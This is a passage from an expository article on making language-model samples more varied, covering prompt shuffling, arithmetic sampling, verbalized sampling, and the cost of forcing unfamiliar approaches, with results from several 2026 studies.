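### Why a model keeps returning to one solution

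Hints and plans change the content of an approach, but on some problems, changing the order in which the model considers its options is enough to vary its output. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, a model's most frequent solution was often the first one a systematic search would reach. The search procedure that best predicted this solution starts with the item that has the fewest possible values and tries those values in the order the prompt lists them.

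Hou and Tang fixed their predictions for 48 new puzzles before generating any answers. Where this procedure and a search in name order led to different solutions, all six models' answers matched this procedure more often, by 26 to 45 percentage points. Reversing the order of the values in the prompt also moved answers towards the solution the procedure predicted for the new order. The procedure describes which answers the models give but not how they compute them, and a substantial share of the answers fit none of the procedures Hou and Tang tried.

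If the order determines the solution, changing it for each sample should produce different solutions. Hou and Tang used software to shuffle the facts and relabel the values at random in each prompt, then translated the answers back. This raised the effective number of solutions, as a share of all valid ones, by 28 to 43 percentage points on their main puzzles, nearly always without a significant loss of validity. Telling the models themselves to choose a valid solution at random changed this share by −3 to +2 points. Verbalized sampling broadened the answers less than shuffling did, by 23 to 24 points in the three models they compared.

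Shuffling fails when the preferred order does not come from the prompt. In a scheduling task, most models favoured the earliest possible meeting time, regardless of the order in which the prompt listed the participants and their commitments. Giving the models a random order in which to try the times made the answers more varied, but four of the six models lost too many valid answers. Hou and Tang also did not test whether shuffling helps a search on problems that a model almost never solves.

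### Spreading the samples at no cost in quality

Plans, hints and shuffled prompts change the distribution the model samples from, so they can lower the quality of a single answer. Arithmetic sampling avoids this. It divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible text, with lengths equal to the texts' probabilities. Ordinary sampling picks independent random points on the line. Arithmetic sampling picks one random point and spaces the others evenly from it, wrapping around at the end. Each sample on its own still follows the model's exact distribution, but two samples are less likely to land on the same text.

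A text with probability 0.05 is certain to appear among 20 evenly spaced samples, but has a 64% chance of appearing among 20 independent ones. For a text with probability 0.001, the chance is about 2% either way. Even spacing therefore makes it less likely that sampling will miss a fairly probable text, but it barely helps find a confident model's rare alternatives.

*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) adds a step that places tokens with similar meanings next to each other on the line. In the usual order, "Christmas" and "christmas" can be far apart, so evenly spaced samples can land on both. On survey questions with many good answers, three samples drawn this way from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the human answers than independent samples. The new token order contributed at most 0.33 points of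 that gain. The gains are small, but the extra work takes only about two microseconds per token.

A related idea, sampling without replacement, forbids exact repeats, but Sato points out that two samples can still have the same meaning in different words.

### What a forced approach costs

A model makes more mistakes when it has to use an unfamiliar approach. Suppose its usual approach to a problem works in 50% of attempts and three others each work in 10%. Four attempts with the usual approach produce at least one success 94% of the time, compared with 64% for one attempt with each approach. If the usual approach never works, trying each approach once still succeeds 27% of the time. It therefore makes sense to start with ordinary samples and switch to planned approaches when a reliable verifier rejects those samples.

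*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) reports that weaker models produce far fewer correct programs with verbalized sampling. The small model Gemma-4-E4B averaged 8.0 correct programs from ten ordinary samples per programming problem, but only 3.3 with verbalized sampling. A model may also not follow the approach it is given. When the prompt named a type of algorithm that the model did not normally use, the share of programs using it rose only from 15% to 35%.

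For strong models, the gain in variety can outweigh the drawbacks. Jangra and Muresan used a Vendi score based on code embeddings to measure the effective number of different correct programs. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 increased this number by about 1.5. Repeatedly asking for a solution unlike the previous ones increased it by 1.0 to 6.2, depending on the model, although part of the largest gains came from having more programs to compare. These requests must run one after another, so they are slower than parallel sampling.

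The stated probabilities seem to be the least useful part of verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with asking for all the answers, on questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possible answers when it stated probabilities and 92.4% when it didn't, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without. In the railway example, the probabilities would have misled a search that tried the most likely approach first.

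### Approaches missing from the list

A model can list only the approaches it can think of, so its plans may miss the same approaches that its ordinary samples miss. Results on the hardest problems in one of Gurung and colleagues' benchmarks are consistent with this. The original model solved 2.0% of them with 64 samples, and the models trained on GROOT and verbalized sampling solved 2.4% and 2.3%, though both trained models improved a great deal on the medium problems. The models could also have failed on the hardest problems because they could not carry out approaches they could name.

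A second model can supply some of the missing ideas, as it did for Wang and colleagues and in tree search with mixed models, but models often favour the same approaches. In Hou and Tang's main puzzles, two models favoured the same solution on 63% to 91% of problems, compared with about 30% expected by chance. When Jangra and Muresan pooled ordinary samples from 24 models, the programs had a diversity score of 6.7. They reached 8.8 with a single model, Gemma-4-31B, by repeatedly asking it for something different.

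Even when Gemma was repeatedly asked for a new approach, its programs were about 70% as diverse as human ones, measured on 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs from each source. The comparison is between one model and many people, but the gap means that Gemma's samples probably left out some workable approaches.
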